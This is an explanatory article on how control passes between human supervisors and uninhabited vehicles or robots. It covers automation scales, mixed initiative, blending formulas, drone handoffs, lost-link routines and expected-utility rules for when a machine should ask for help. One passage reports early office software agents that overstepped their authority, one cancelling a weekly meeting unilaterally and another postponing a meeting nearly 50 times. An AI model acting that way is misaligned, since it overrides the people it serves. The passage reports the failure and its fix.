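# Human supervision of uninhabited vehicles and robots: how control is handed between person and machine

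## What is supervisory control, and what counts as a handoff?

An uninhabited system is a vehicle or robot with no operator aboard, such as a military drone, a driverless taxi or a tracked robot that crawls into a collapsed building. Some of these machines move only while a distant person works the controls, which engineers call teleoperation. Under supervisory control, a person sets the goal, watches and occasionally steps in, while a computer controls the machine from moment to moment. A handoff is a transfer of control, or of a single decision, between person and machine or between two people.

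Much of this vocabulary goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remote manipulators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first modern remote arms, from around 1945, let nuclear workers handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Over longer distances, the signal takes time to travel, so the operator has to move the arm a little, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again, as Sheridan describes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. Laboratory experiments had exposed this problem by 1965, and it then occurred on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. Supervisory control avoids the repeated waiting because the operator sends an instruction instead of a stream of movements, and a computer at the far end carries it out with its own sensors. This helps even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object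 faster than a distant person can.

Sheridan compared the human supervisor and the machine to a boss and a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals, constraints and contingency plans, and the machine sends back information about its progress and difficulties and, on request, raw sensor data.

### What the supervisor does

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They usually come in that order and may repeat, as Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) explain in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory.

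When a drone is used to search a hillside for a missing walker, the supervisor plans before take-off which slopes to cover first and from what height. The supervisor then teaches the drone by putting that plan into a form its computer can execute, with waypoints, the spacing between search lines, and what to do if the data connection drops. During the flight, the supervisor monitors the battery, the position and the video. If the wind keeps pushing the drone off its line, the supervisor can intervene by redrawing the route and letting the drone fly it, which takes back one decision, or by flying the drone by hand. Flying by hand is a takeover, a handoff in which a person assumes control from the machine. After the flight, the supervisor may learn that low sun hid half the slope, so the next flight should start from the other side.

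The functions depend on one another. Chen and colleagues note that complex tasks need more planning and teaching, and that the quality of both determines how much the supervisor then has to monitor and intervene.

A supervisor has time for other work while the drone flies its pattern, and armed forces wanted to use that time. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) introduces and summarizes the work of HFM-078, a NATO task group with members from seven countries. The group's aim was "force multiplication", or more military effect from the same number of people. One example is going from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three vehicles. (The group preferred "uninhabited" to "unmanned" because both women and men serve.) A successor group, HFM-170, whose report came out in 2012, concentrated on how one operator could supervise several vehicles.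 The *Introduction* to that report (Draper and van Breda) lists 15 technology demonstrations in eight countries, many of them live tests with air, ground or water vehicles.

Roboticists call the number of robots one person can operate at once fan-out. Automation can raise fan-out, but HFM-078 concluded that it does not in itself reduce workload, because supervising may take more mental effort than steering. The group also did not expect to remove people altogether, and held that a human must make the final decision to engage a target, whatever the vehicle can do by itself.

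### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, they proposed it to counter the popular view in the 1970s that a system was either automated or not. The scale is usually condensed as follows.

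| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
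| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for handoffs. Suppose the search drone's software proposes leaving the planned route to look at a warm patch in the trees, and the supervisor is busy with something else and doesn't respond. At level 5 the drone stays on its route, but at level 6 it goes to look.

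In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also asked which part of the work the computer does. They distinguished four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The drone might automatically point its camera and pick out warm shapes, let the supervisor choose what to investigate, and then fly there without help, so no single level would describe it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Chen and colleagues give the example of level 10, the top of the scale, where having nothing to do but watch can make the supervisor complacent.

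Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, list six problems with the scale, several of them serious. One concerns the order of the levels. A computer that only shortlists options sits low on the scale, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the shortlist may settle the decision. The scale also mixes parts of the task, such as selecting an action, with teamwork, such as approving an action or reporting on it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the four stages separate some of these functions, but object that they still leave out how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work.

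"Autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine in the middle of the scale may be able to do every part of its task and still do nothing until a person tells it to. Johnson and colleagues would call it fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all autonomous in the second. How autonomous a machine is also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were supposed to complete a course unaided, but a car that managed it would still have been no use for fetching groceries.

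Copying is partly to blame. The 1978 table filled three pages, with separate columns for what the human and the computer do and arrows between them, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers dropped the columns and applied the list to whole systems. The wording also changed slightly. In Johnson and colleagues' reprint, the computer at level 7 acts and then "necessarily informs" the human, but in Chen and colleagues' version it informs the operator "as necessary", which is close to level 9. Sheridan later expressed surprise that people had taken the levels so seriously. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the complaint that the scale gives designers no guidance by saying that the original paper was never meant to provide any.

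That is a good defence of the 1978 table, but not of how others have used it. The scale works for describing who does what in one decision. It misleads as a grade for an entire vehicle, especially because rival scales use the same numbers for different things. HFM-078 describes a ten-level scale for drones in which levels 5 and above refer to how a group of aircraft works together. A more recent proposal, *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, replaces the single scale with six forms of autonomy. Three concern what the robot and human each do while the robot is running, one concerns human involvement beforehand, and two concern how the robot expresses autonomy in its behaviour.

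### Who can change the level

A level can change during a mission. Under adjustable autonomy, also called human-initiative control, only the person can change it. Under adaptive autonomy, or robot-initiative control, only the machine can. Under mixed-initiative control, either can start a change.

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, built all three into one simulated wilderness search. A participant supervised 200 robot searchers looking for five missing people, with items from their backpacks scattered as clues. The robots could sweep the ground coarsely, 30 metres apart, or finely, 6 metres apart.

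In the adaptive version the participant gave the robots no orders and only sorted their finds into "keep" and "reject". When the participant confirmed a backpack item, a software rule switched some of the robots to a fine search around it. The participant's click triggered the switch but didn't order it, so the version still counts as adaptive. In the adjustable version the robots changed roles only on the supervisor's orders, and robots with a low level of responsibility stopped after an assigned sweep and waited for new instructions. In the mixed version the supervisor could send robots to an area, but the robots also began fine searches themselves and chose their next area after finishing an assigned one.

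People have used "mixed-initiative" loosely. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) tries to fix its meaning for robots, defining it as a strategy in which humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative from (to) each other" during a mission. An initiative here is an element of the mission, from low-level control of the robot's motion to setting goals. It is mixed only if each member of the team has the authority to step in and seize it. If a person can interrupt the robot but the robot can never interrupt the person, the initiative is not mixed.

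Their taxonomy sorts systems along three dimensions, which correspond to what, when and how.

*Span of mixed initiative* is the "what". Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and list which of these the human can control and which the robot can. The span is the number of elements that appear in both lists:

$$|I_{\text{human}} \cap I_{\text{robot}}|$$

A system with a span of 0 is disjoint, 1 is slightly joint, 2 is mostly joint and 3 is significantly joint. If the supervisor of the search drone sets the goal and plans the route, and the drone alone executes it, the span is 0, regardless of how much work each does.

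*Initiative reasoning capacity* describes how the robot decides when to take or give up the initiative. Reactive systems respond directly to a trigger, such as an obstacle in front of a sensor. Deliberative systems use a model of the operator, the task and the surroundings to weigh the costs and benefits of stepping in. Hybrid systems do both, since an emergency may leave no time to deliberate.

*Initiative handoff coordination* is how the person and the robot coordinate a transfer of initiative. Explicit coordination uses open communication, such as a warning before the robot takes over. In implicit coordination, the partners anticipate each other, which works only if they share an accurate picture of the task and of each other's jobs. Adaptive coordination switches between the two as conditions change. Some systems have no coordination, and one party takes the initiative without arranging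 it with the other.

Jiang and Arkin then sorted 16 systems and classed half as disjoint, although their designers had called them mixed-initiative. One was the planning software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which the user triggered every planning operation. Another was a rescue robot that looked for victims while a person drove it, and neither could take over the other's job. Of the eight systems that qualified as mixed-initiative, only one coordinated its handoffs explicitly. Hardin and Goodrich's searchers also qualified, and were classed as slightly joint, reactive and uncoordinated.

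The categories are open to some interpretation. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a robot that an operator could drive with a joypad or send to a point on a map with a click. Both the operator and the software could switch between these modes. Chiou and colleagues class the system as mostly joint because both parties have initiative over navigation and over switching modes. But switching is not one of Jiang and Arkin's three mission elements, so a stricter count would give a span of 1.

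### Trading, sharing and the direction of a handoff

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, show that a single car can do both. Steering is shared when the wheel gently pushes towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers. Control of speed is traded when adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car in front, leaving the driver to supervise.

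Writers often use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a person. De Winter and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean that the person and the machine must act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A warning light does not qualify, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out. The computer that keeps an unstable fighter aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that part of the job. The three researchers had debated in front of students for ten years whether sharing or trading control suits driving better. They eventually agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading works better in simple ones.

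Strictly speaking, a handoff happens only in trading, where control passes at a particular moment. In sharing, the balance of control can shift without any such moment. Jiang and Arkin describe a joystick on which the operator and the robot both exert force, and the net force moves the robot. The robot resists the operator's push when its sensors detect an obstacle, but neither of them has sole control at any point.

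A handoff can pass control from machine to person or from person to machine, and either side can start it. Control passes to the person when a drone's supervisor takes over the steering, or when the software reaches its limits and requests help. It passes to the machine when the supervisor sets a destination and lets the drone fly itself there, or when the machine takes over without a command, as an emergency braking system does when it overrides a driver. A handoff can also transfer a decision without transferring the steering. For example, a drone can send its supervisor a picture, ask whether the shape in it is a person, and keep flying while it waits for the answer.

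Handoffs between operators get less attention, but HFM-078 rated them among the most complex and risky phases of operating an uninhabited vehicle. On a long drone flight, one crew may relieve another at the same control station, one station may pass the aircraft to another, or crew members may pass a task among themselves. Transfers between dissimilar stations are especially hard because the two systems have to be synchronised first.

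### Knowing the situation before taking control

A person who receives control has to know what is going on, which is called situation awareness. In the standard account, from 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley described three levels of it, which are unrelated to the ten levels of automation. The first is perceiving what is relevant in the surroundings, the second is understanding what it means, and the third is anticipating what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees that a parked car's front wheel is turned, realises that the car might pull out, and expects to have to brake. The drone's supervisor might notice that the battery is draining quickly, recognise that a headwind is the cause, and work out that the drone will not get home unless it turns back now.

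As well as being aware of the surroundings, a supervisor needs mode awareness, which means knowing which of its settings the automation is currently using. Someone who lacks it can make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. For example, a supervisor who knows where a hillside is might still fly a drone into it because they believe the drone is holding its height automatically when it is waiting for manual commands.

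HFM-078 used Endsley's levels to set a condition for transferring control. The operator gaining control should have at least as much situation awareness as the one giving it up, and should aim for the third level before accepting. The group wrote this for handoffs between people, where the outgoing operator can often brief the incoming one. A person taking over from software has to work out the situation from a display, often after a long period of watching. By then their awareness and skill may already have declined, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

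## By what steps does control change hands?

A complete handoff includes a trigger, a request or announcement, time for the receiver to understand the situation, matching of control settings, a transfer of authority and a confirmation. It also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. Real systems often combine or omit steps, and a missing step may go unnoticed until a conflict arises between the person and the machine.

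### From trigger to fallback

Suppose fog reaches the hillside where the search drone is flying, and the software can no longer pick out the trees reliably. The trigger is whatever starts the transfer, in this case a fall in image quality below some threshold. It has to come early enough to leave time for the remaining steps, and choosing the threshold is hard. The trigger can also be a person's judgement. Chiou and colleagues report that operators of their joypad-and-map robot changed modes because the robot was doing badly, because the situation called for it, or because they drifted back to a favourite mode. Without a trigger, the drone flies on into the fog while its supervisor assumes that nothing has changed.

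The software then has to alert the supervisor, and the alert should give the reason and the time available. The supervisor can refuse the handover if the alert is a request, but not if it is an announcement. If the alert is missing or too faint, the supervisor has to learn of the problem from the drone's odd behaviour, which takes time.

Next the supervisor has to find out where the drone is, what it was about to do, and why the software cannot continue. A supervisor who skips this step may steer the drone into the ridge while trying to get it out of the fog.

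The receiving controls also have to match what the vehicle is already doing. If the drone is cruising at half power and the supervisor's throttle lever is at zero, switching control cuts the motors. A mismatched lever contributed to the crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, after the pilot moved control to a neighbouring console. Control engineers call a switch without a jolt a "bumpless transfer".

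*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the jolt on a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands. An AI model ran the robot from camera images, and a person wearing motion-tracking gloves could take over by pressing a pedal. With ordinary switching, the robot's hand snapped to match the person's hand. If the robot was gripping a drill and the person's hand was relaxed, the grip could fail. In 30 takeovers on each of two tasks, ordinary switching often made the robot drop its tool or let go of the drill's trigger.

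The solution copies only the changes in the person's finger positions since the moment of takeover, so a still hand causes no movement. It cut the average jump by 99.8% on a task with a bread clip, and the robot kept its grip in nearly every trial. The drawback is that the person's fingers and the robot's no longer line up exactly. In a separate test with two operators, the new method reduced failed grasps of small parts from eight to one, but the operators pulled a drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 10 of 10 using the ordinary method.

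Once the settings match, authority can switch, and from then on only one side's commands should count. If the software keeps correcting the drone's height while the supervisor tries to descend, the two work against each other. It is worse if the software gives up control before the supervisor's station has taken it, because then nobody is flying the drone.

Both sides then need confirmation that the switch happened. Pilots do this aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other replying "I have control". For a drone, the acknowledgement should come from the aircraft itself, because a control station can show that a command was sent even if the aircraft didn't accept it. Without confirmation, the supervisor and the software may each wait for the other to act.

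The fallback covers the case where the supervisor is busy, asleep or out of the room. The search drone might climb above the fog and hover, and a robotaxi moves to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The fallback also sets the deadline for answering the request, because it needs time to work. If the fog will blind the drone in 40 seconds and the climb takes 15, the supervisor has 25 seconds to respond before the climb must start.

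### Switching, sliding and blending

The simplest arrangement is discrete switching, where control passes all at once, as on Chiou and colleagues' robot. It is easy to display and understand, but a supervisor who takes over because of one problem must take over everything else too. Someone who only wants the search drone to fly lower may also have to steer it, hold its speed and point its camera.

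Sliding autonomy avoids this by transferring individual functions. The supervisor can take control of height, for example, and leave the rest to the software. Robot arms can divide a task in the same way. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes a system in which the robot controls the angle of a cylinder while the person inserts it into a socket. The drawback is that there are more ways to be confused about who is doing what. If either side can hold each of five functions, there are 32 possible arrangements, and the supervisor has to know which one is in force.

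In blending, both sides command the same movement at the same time. Dragan and Srinivasa gave this a general form. At each instant the robot takes the person's input, $U$, and its own prediction of what the person wants it to do next, $P$, and combines them:

$$\text{robot's action} = (1-\alpha)U + \alpha P$$

The weight α, called the arbitration function, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the machine does. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that discrete switching is the special case in which the weight jumps directly between 0 and 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes linear blending as the de facto standard for shared-control path planning outside wheelchair research.

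Suppose the supervisor pushes the stick to fly the search drone straight ahead at 4 metres per second. The software predicts that the supervisor is heading for a warm patch ahead and to the right. On its own, it would fly the drone at 2 metres per second forward and 3 to the right.

| α | Forward speed (m/s) | Speed to the right (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
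| 1 | 2 | 3 |

How much help the supervisor gets therefore depends on α. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that it should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence uses the distance $d$ to the predicted goal, and a distance $D$ beyond which the robot has no confidence at all:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

If $D$ is 40 metres, the drone's confidence is 0.25 when the warm patch is 30 metres away and 0.75 when it is 10 metres away. A designer could set α equal to $c$, or choose a more cautious or bolder value.

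Dragan and Srinivasa compared a "timid" and an "aggressive" rule for giving control to a robot arm. Eight students moved the arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera, and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. Under the timid rule, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never became total. Under the aggressive rule, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive rule took 19.4 seconds longer on average, but the researchers had arranged for the robot to start with the wrong object in half the tasks. When the task was hard and the robot was right, the aggressive rule was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that it would save time overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure comes from eight people and one arm, so it can't be applied to other machines, but which rule is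 faster should generally depend on how often the robot is wrong.

When the robot's prediction was wrong, the students quickly noticed and pushed against its motion, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. When the prediction was right, some followed the robot's movements without realising that they were not in control. That did no harm in a grasping task, but a person who does not know who has control will struggle when the machine suddenly needs help.

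Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot with the weight fixed at 0.5, so that the operator's joypad and the obstacle-avoidance software count equally. If a vehicle with that weight is heading for a tree, and the operator steers 20 degrees left while the software steers 20 degrees right, the vehicle continues straight ahead. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can always escape a standstill in which the two inputs cancel, unless the software opposes every possible input in exactly the right proportion, but their proof does not cover collisions.

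Another method feeds the person's input into the software's calculation and lets only the software command the robot. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) calls this policy shaping. It avoids the bad averages but takes more computing. Users have also reported feeling less comfortable with it, even though it performed better in some situations.

Blending can also make a takeover less abrupt. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected training data by having people correct a robot arm during tasks such as putting a can in a cupboard. The person's share of control grew when their commands and the robot's diverged, when the robot was uncertain, or when the person pushed harder. The software also calculated separate α values for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, which makes the blending similar to sliding autonomy.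 The jolt at the start and end of a correction was 57% smaller than with a full takeover, although the 14 novices in a user study did not find the movement smoother.

In a simulated coffee-making task, blending with a varying α delayed the person's control only slightly. The arm came to follow the person's command within 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a full takeover. With α fixed at 0.5, it took 1.15 seconds, so a fixed blend looks like a poor choice wherever a person may need control quickly.

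There is no general rule for which arrangement fits which job. NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012), which resulted from a workshop of about 50 researchers in Prague, concluded that engineers and operators needed better models for dividing tasks between people and machines.

### Consent and exception

When a handoff concerns a decision rather than steering, the designer has to choose what the machine does if the person doesn't respond. Under management by consent (level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale), the machine waits for approval before acting. Under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless the person objects.

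Management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the supervisor objects, saves the supervisor work, but a veto is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose the search drone gives 20 seconds' notice of a detour. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to finish another job and 10 to understand the proposal, the drone will have left before the supervisor can object, so the machine has in effect made the decision.

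Consent fails in other ways. The drone may circle and drain its battery while it waits for approval. A supervisor who receives dozens of sensible requests may start approving them without reading them, so that consent works like exception but takes longer.

The choice depends on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more harm. An unnecessary detour over some trees does little harm, so management by exception suits it. Firing a weapon is irreversible, and the NATO group HFM-078 requires a human to make the final decision to engage a target, which amounts to management by consent. If a drone is about to hit a ridge, waiting for approval is more dangerous than an unwanted turn, so the software should probably act first and report afterwards.

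### Calling a play

Approving actions one at a time still takes a lot of attention. An operator can instead delegate several actions together by calling a play. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain or quarterback calls a named plan and the players fill in the details. In Playbook, an interface that Christopher Miller and colleagues developed for uninhabited vehicles, a play defines a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour for each vehicle.

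The operator can then adjust the play. For the hillside search, the operator might call "search north slope" and leave the rest to the software, or might also supply part of the plan (start at the stream), forbid something (do not cross the road), require something (use the thermal camera) or state a priority (speed before thoroughness). Calling the play hands over a group of functions at once, and the operator can take back any one of them by changing that part of the plan.

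Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that people can rarely delegate to automation as flexibly as they delegate to each other. They expected more flexible delegation to improve awareness, balance mental workload and help people rely on automation more accurately.

Early tests used a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had participants run up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, manual waypoints or both. They reported that the flexible interface improved performance.

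*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) reports a later test with a more mixed result. It recruited six pairs of young men who played video games at least ten hours a week and had never flown a drone. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones and had to fire on high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. They worked manually, with tools for managing the cameras, or with three plays. One play watched chosen points, one followed a road, and one locked the cameras on a target and readied the laser and weapon. The participant still had to engage the laser and fire.

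| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in firing on targets | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to fire on a target in the urban area | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall mission score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Plays halved the firing time in the urban area and helped participants mark civilian vehicles more accurately. Fern and colleagues conclude that plays performed best overall, but the difference in overall score between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. The score ignored speed, which counts in favour of plays. But participants using plays answered fewer messages than those working manually, and rated their workload about the same. The camera tools performed badly even though participants found them easy to use. Fern and colleagues suggest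 that each play matched a task participants had been given, whereas with the tools they had to work out which to use and when.

Plays help only in the situations they were designed for. When none fits, an operator used to calling plays may pick the closest one anyway, or may be out of practice at doing the job by hand.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built plays into IMPACT, a control station from which one operator supervises a mixed group of simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator calls a play, the software proposes a vehicle and a route, and the operator can change either before approving. IMPACT combines delegation with management by consent, but the operator consents once per plan instead of once per movement.

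### From one operator to another

Pairs of participants in Fern and colleagues' study also had to pass drones to each other. A participant who wanted a partner's drone pressed a "request" button, the partner approved, and control moved at once. Participants were told to give up a drone if their partner needed it for a more important task. Both could see every drone's video and flight path throughout, so the receiver could get oriented before asking. Icons marked the drones that a participant did not control. The procedure had no way to transfer control if the partner failed to respond, which is tolerable in a simulation but would be a serious gap in a real operation.

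Passing a real aircraft between stations takes more work. The outgoing operator has to brief the incoming one on the aircraft's position, fuel, faults and permissions, and on what it will do if it loses its link. The receiving station has to connect to the aircraft and match its settings. Ideally, the outgoing station stays ready to resume control until the receiving station has sent a harmless command and seen the aircraft carry it out.

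At a change of shift, the aircraft may stay with the same station, so the settings already match. But knowledge that no display shows can still be lost. The outgoing supervisor may know that a ground team has asked the drone to keep clear of one gully, or that the battery gauge reads high. If the briefing omits such details, the new supervisor will misunderstand the state of the search even though the drone is working.

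In September 2026, Airbus transferred control between separate sites while testing the MQ-72C in Grand Prairie, Texas. The MQ-72C is an uncrewed version of the company's Lakota helicopter, meant to carry supplies for the US Marines. People more than 20 kilometres from the main team took control with a portable tablet, commanded a series of autonomous behaviours, and then passed control back to the main ground station, according to Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026).

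Control probably changed hands in the air, since Airbus calls the event a flight test, but its announcement does not state that the helicopter was airborne at either transfer. It also does not describe how the two stations matched their settings or confirmed the switch. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away* that the MQ-72C flew under remote command in five separate demonstrations for the US Army. Those flights had a safety pilot, who never touched the controls.

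An operator can control an aircraft from far away without a handoff. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, had controlled an MQ-25A refuelling drone at a Boeing site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away, through a satellite network. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) mentions neither a flight nor a transfer of control from another station. The test demonstrated a working connection, which a handoff at sea would also need.

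### When the link fails

When terrain, interference or a broken radio cuts the data link, control passes to the machine without anyone choosing it, whether or not the machine is ready. The supervisor cannot help at that point, so someone has to prepare each step beforehand.

When a drone loses its link to the station, a timer usually triggers the handover. The two exchange regular messages, and if none arrives for a set period, the drone treats the link as lost. If the period is too short, a brief dropout ends the mission, but if it is too long, the drone keeps following an old command, perhaps towards a hillside. The two directions of the link can fail separately, so a supervisor may still receive video from a drone that no longer receives commands.

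A ground robot that loses its link can often stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so it needs a stored routine. It might climb to regain a line of sight, fly to a chosen point, and circle there while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it flies home and lands, or heads for a place where a crash would hurt nobody. Its fuel or battery limits how long it can circle. A drone with 12 minutes of power left and a 7-minute flight home can circle for less than 5 minutes.

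A drone that has lost its link can still track its own position, but the supervisor and air traffic controllers have to work it out from the plan. Predictability therefore matters more than cleverness in the drone's lost-link routine. In US airspace, a drone with a transponder can also send the code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link.

A stored routine can go out of date. If the search drone crosses a ridge after take-off, a straight flight home at its current height may hit the ridge. The supervisor therefore has to update the routine as the search moves on, and a new operator needs to know the current routine before accepting the aircraft.

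When the connection returns, the safer design keeps the drone on the routine it followed during the outage until the supervisor has seen its position, matched the controls and deliberately taken back control. If control returned automatically, the drone might respond to a stick in the wrong position or to commands still queued from the outage.

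## How can a machine work out when to hand over control or ask for help?

A machine should ask for help when the benefit of a person's answer is likely to outweigh the harm from the interruption and the wait. To apply that rule, its software needs estimates of how well the machine would do alone, how much better a person would do, how soon the person will answer and how much harm the delay will do. Most systems estimate one or two of these and rely on assumptions for the rest.

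### Planning whom to ask and how long to wait

The most complete mathematics for this problem comes from work on office software. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave members of their group software assistants called Fridays, which could postpone meetings, order lunch and volunteer their users for presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed. When a Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while the other attendees were waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the Friday made the decision itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

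Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences that set out whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes. Under the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the software agent. A strategy can also include actions that buy time, such as postponing the meeting once. A search drone in fog might ask its supervisor, wait ten seconds, climb into clear air, ask again and then fly home if there is still no answer.

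The software compares strategies by their expected utility, which is their average value over everything that might happen. If the machine asks a person and takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected utility is:

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_M(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

- $P(t)$ is the probability density of the person's answer arriving at time $t$.
- $Q_H(t)$ is the expected quality of the person's decision, which counts both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do.
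- $Q_M(T)$ is the expected quality of the machine's own decision.
- $W(t)$ is the total cost of having waited until time $t$.

The first part of the formula covers answers that arrive in time. The second covers cases where no answer arrives in time, and the machine has lost the full waiting time and must still decide for itself.

The best moment to stop is when another second of waiting costs as much as it can be expected to bring. If answers arrive at a constant rate $r$ and the quality of both decisions stays the same, that moment satisfies:

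$$r\,(Q_H - Q_M) = W'(T)$$

Suppose the search drone has found a warm shape and must choose between circling it and moving on. The supervisor's answer is worth 4 units more than the drone's own choice, and answers arrive at a rate of 0.05 per second, or after 20 seconds on average. Each second of waiting therefore brings an expected gain of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units. Waiting also drains the battery, and the resulting loss grows with time, reaching $0.01t$ units per second after $t$ seconds. After 5 seconds the loss is only 0.05 units per second, so the drone should keep waiting. At 20 seconds it reaches 0.2, equal to the expected gain, and the drone should decide for itself.

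If the supervisor is busier and takes 40 seconds to answer on average, the drone should stop waiting after only 10 seconds, because each second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

| Average time to answer | Stop waiting after | Chance of an answer by then | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 40 s | 98% | 3.0 units |
| 20 s | 20 s | 63% | 1.5 units |
| 40 s | 10 s | 22% | 0.5 units |

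The last column does not account for interrupting the supervisor. If each request takes up one unit of their attention, the drone should ask in the first two cases and decide alone in the third.

The result also depends on the penalty for waiting growing faster over time. If the penalty always grew by 0.1 units per second, that rate would never reach 0.2, and the drone should wait for as long as the answer takes. Scerri and colleagues show that, in general, a machine that was right to ask has no reason to take the decision back if the penalty grows at a steady rate and an answer is equally likely to arrive at every moment.

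Buying time can be valued in the same way. Suppose that after 20 seconds without an answer, the drone can slow down to save power, which resets the penalty for waiting to its starting level. The drone is then back in the position where asking was worth 1.5 units, so slowing down is worthwhile if the loss from doing so is less than that. Scerri and colleagues found that buying time helps most when the chance of a prompt answer is neither very high nor very low. They also prevented Friday from postponing any meeting more than three times.

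Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The improved Friday calculated in advance what to do in each of about 2,800 combinations of circumstances, and it never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and some of the users had built the system.

Applying the method to vehicles is harder because a drone supervisor's response time may change from one minute to the next, whereas Scerri and colleagues could estimate that users took five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. Their model also treats each decision separately, although they acknowledge that people answer each request more slowly when they receive many. Later researchers extended the strategies to urgent actions and to actions that can be interrupted. *Open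 Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such rules to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control.

### Allowing for an operator who may step in

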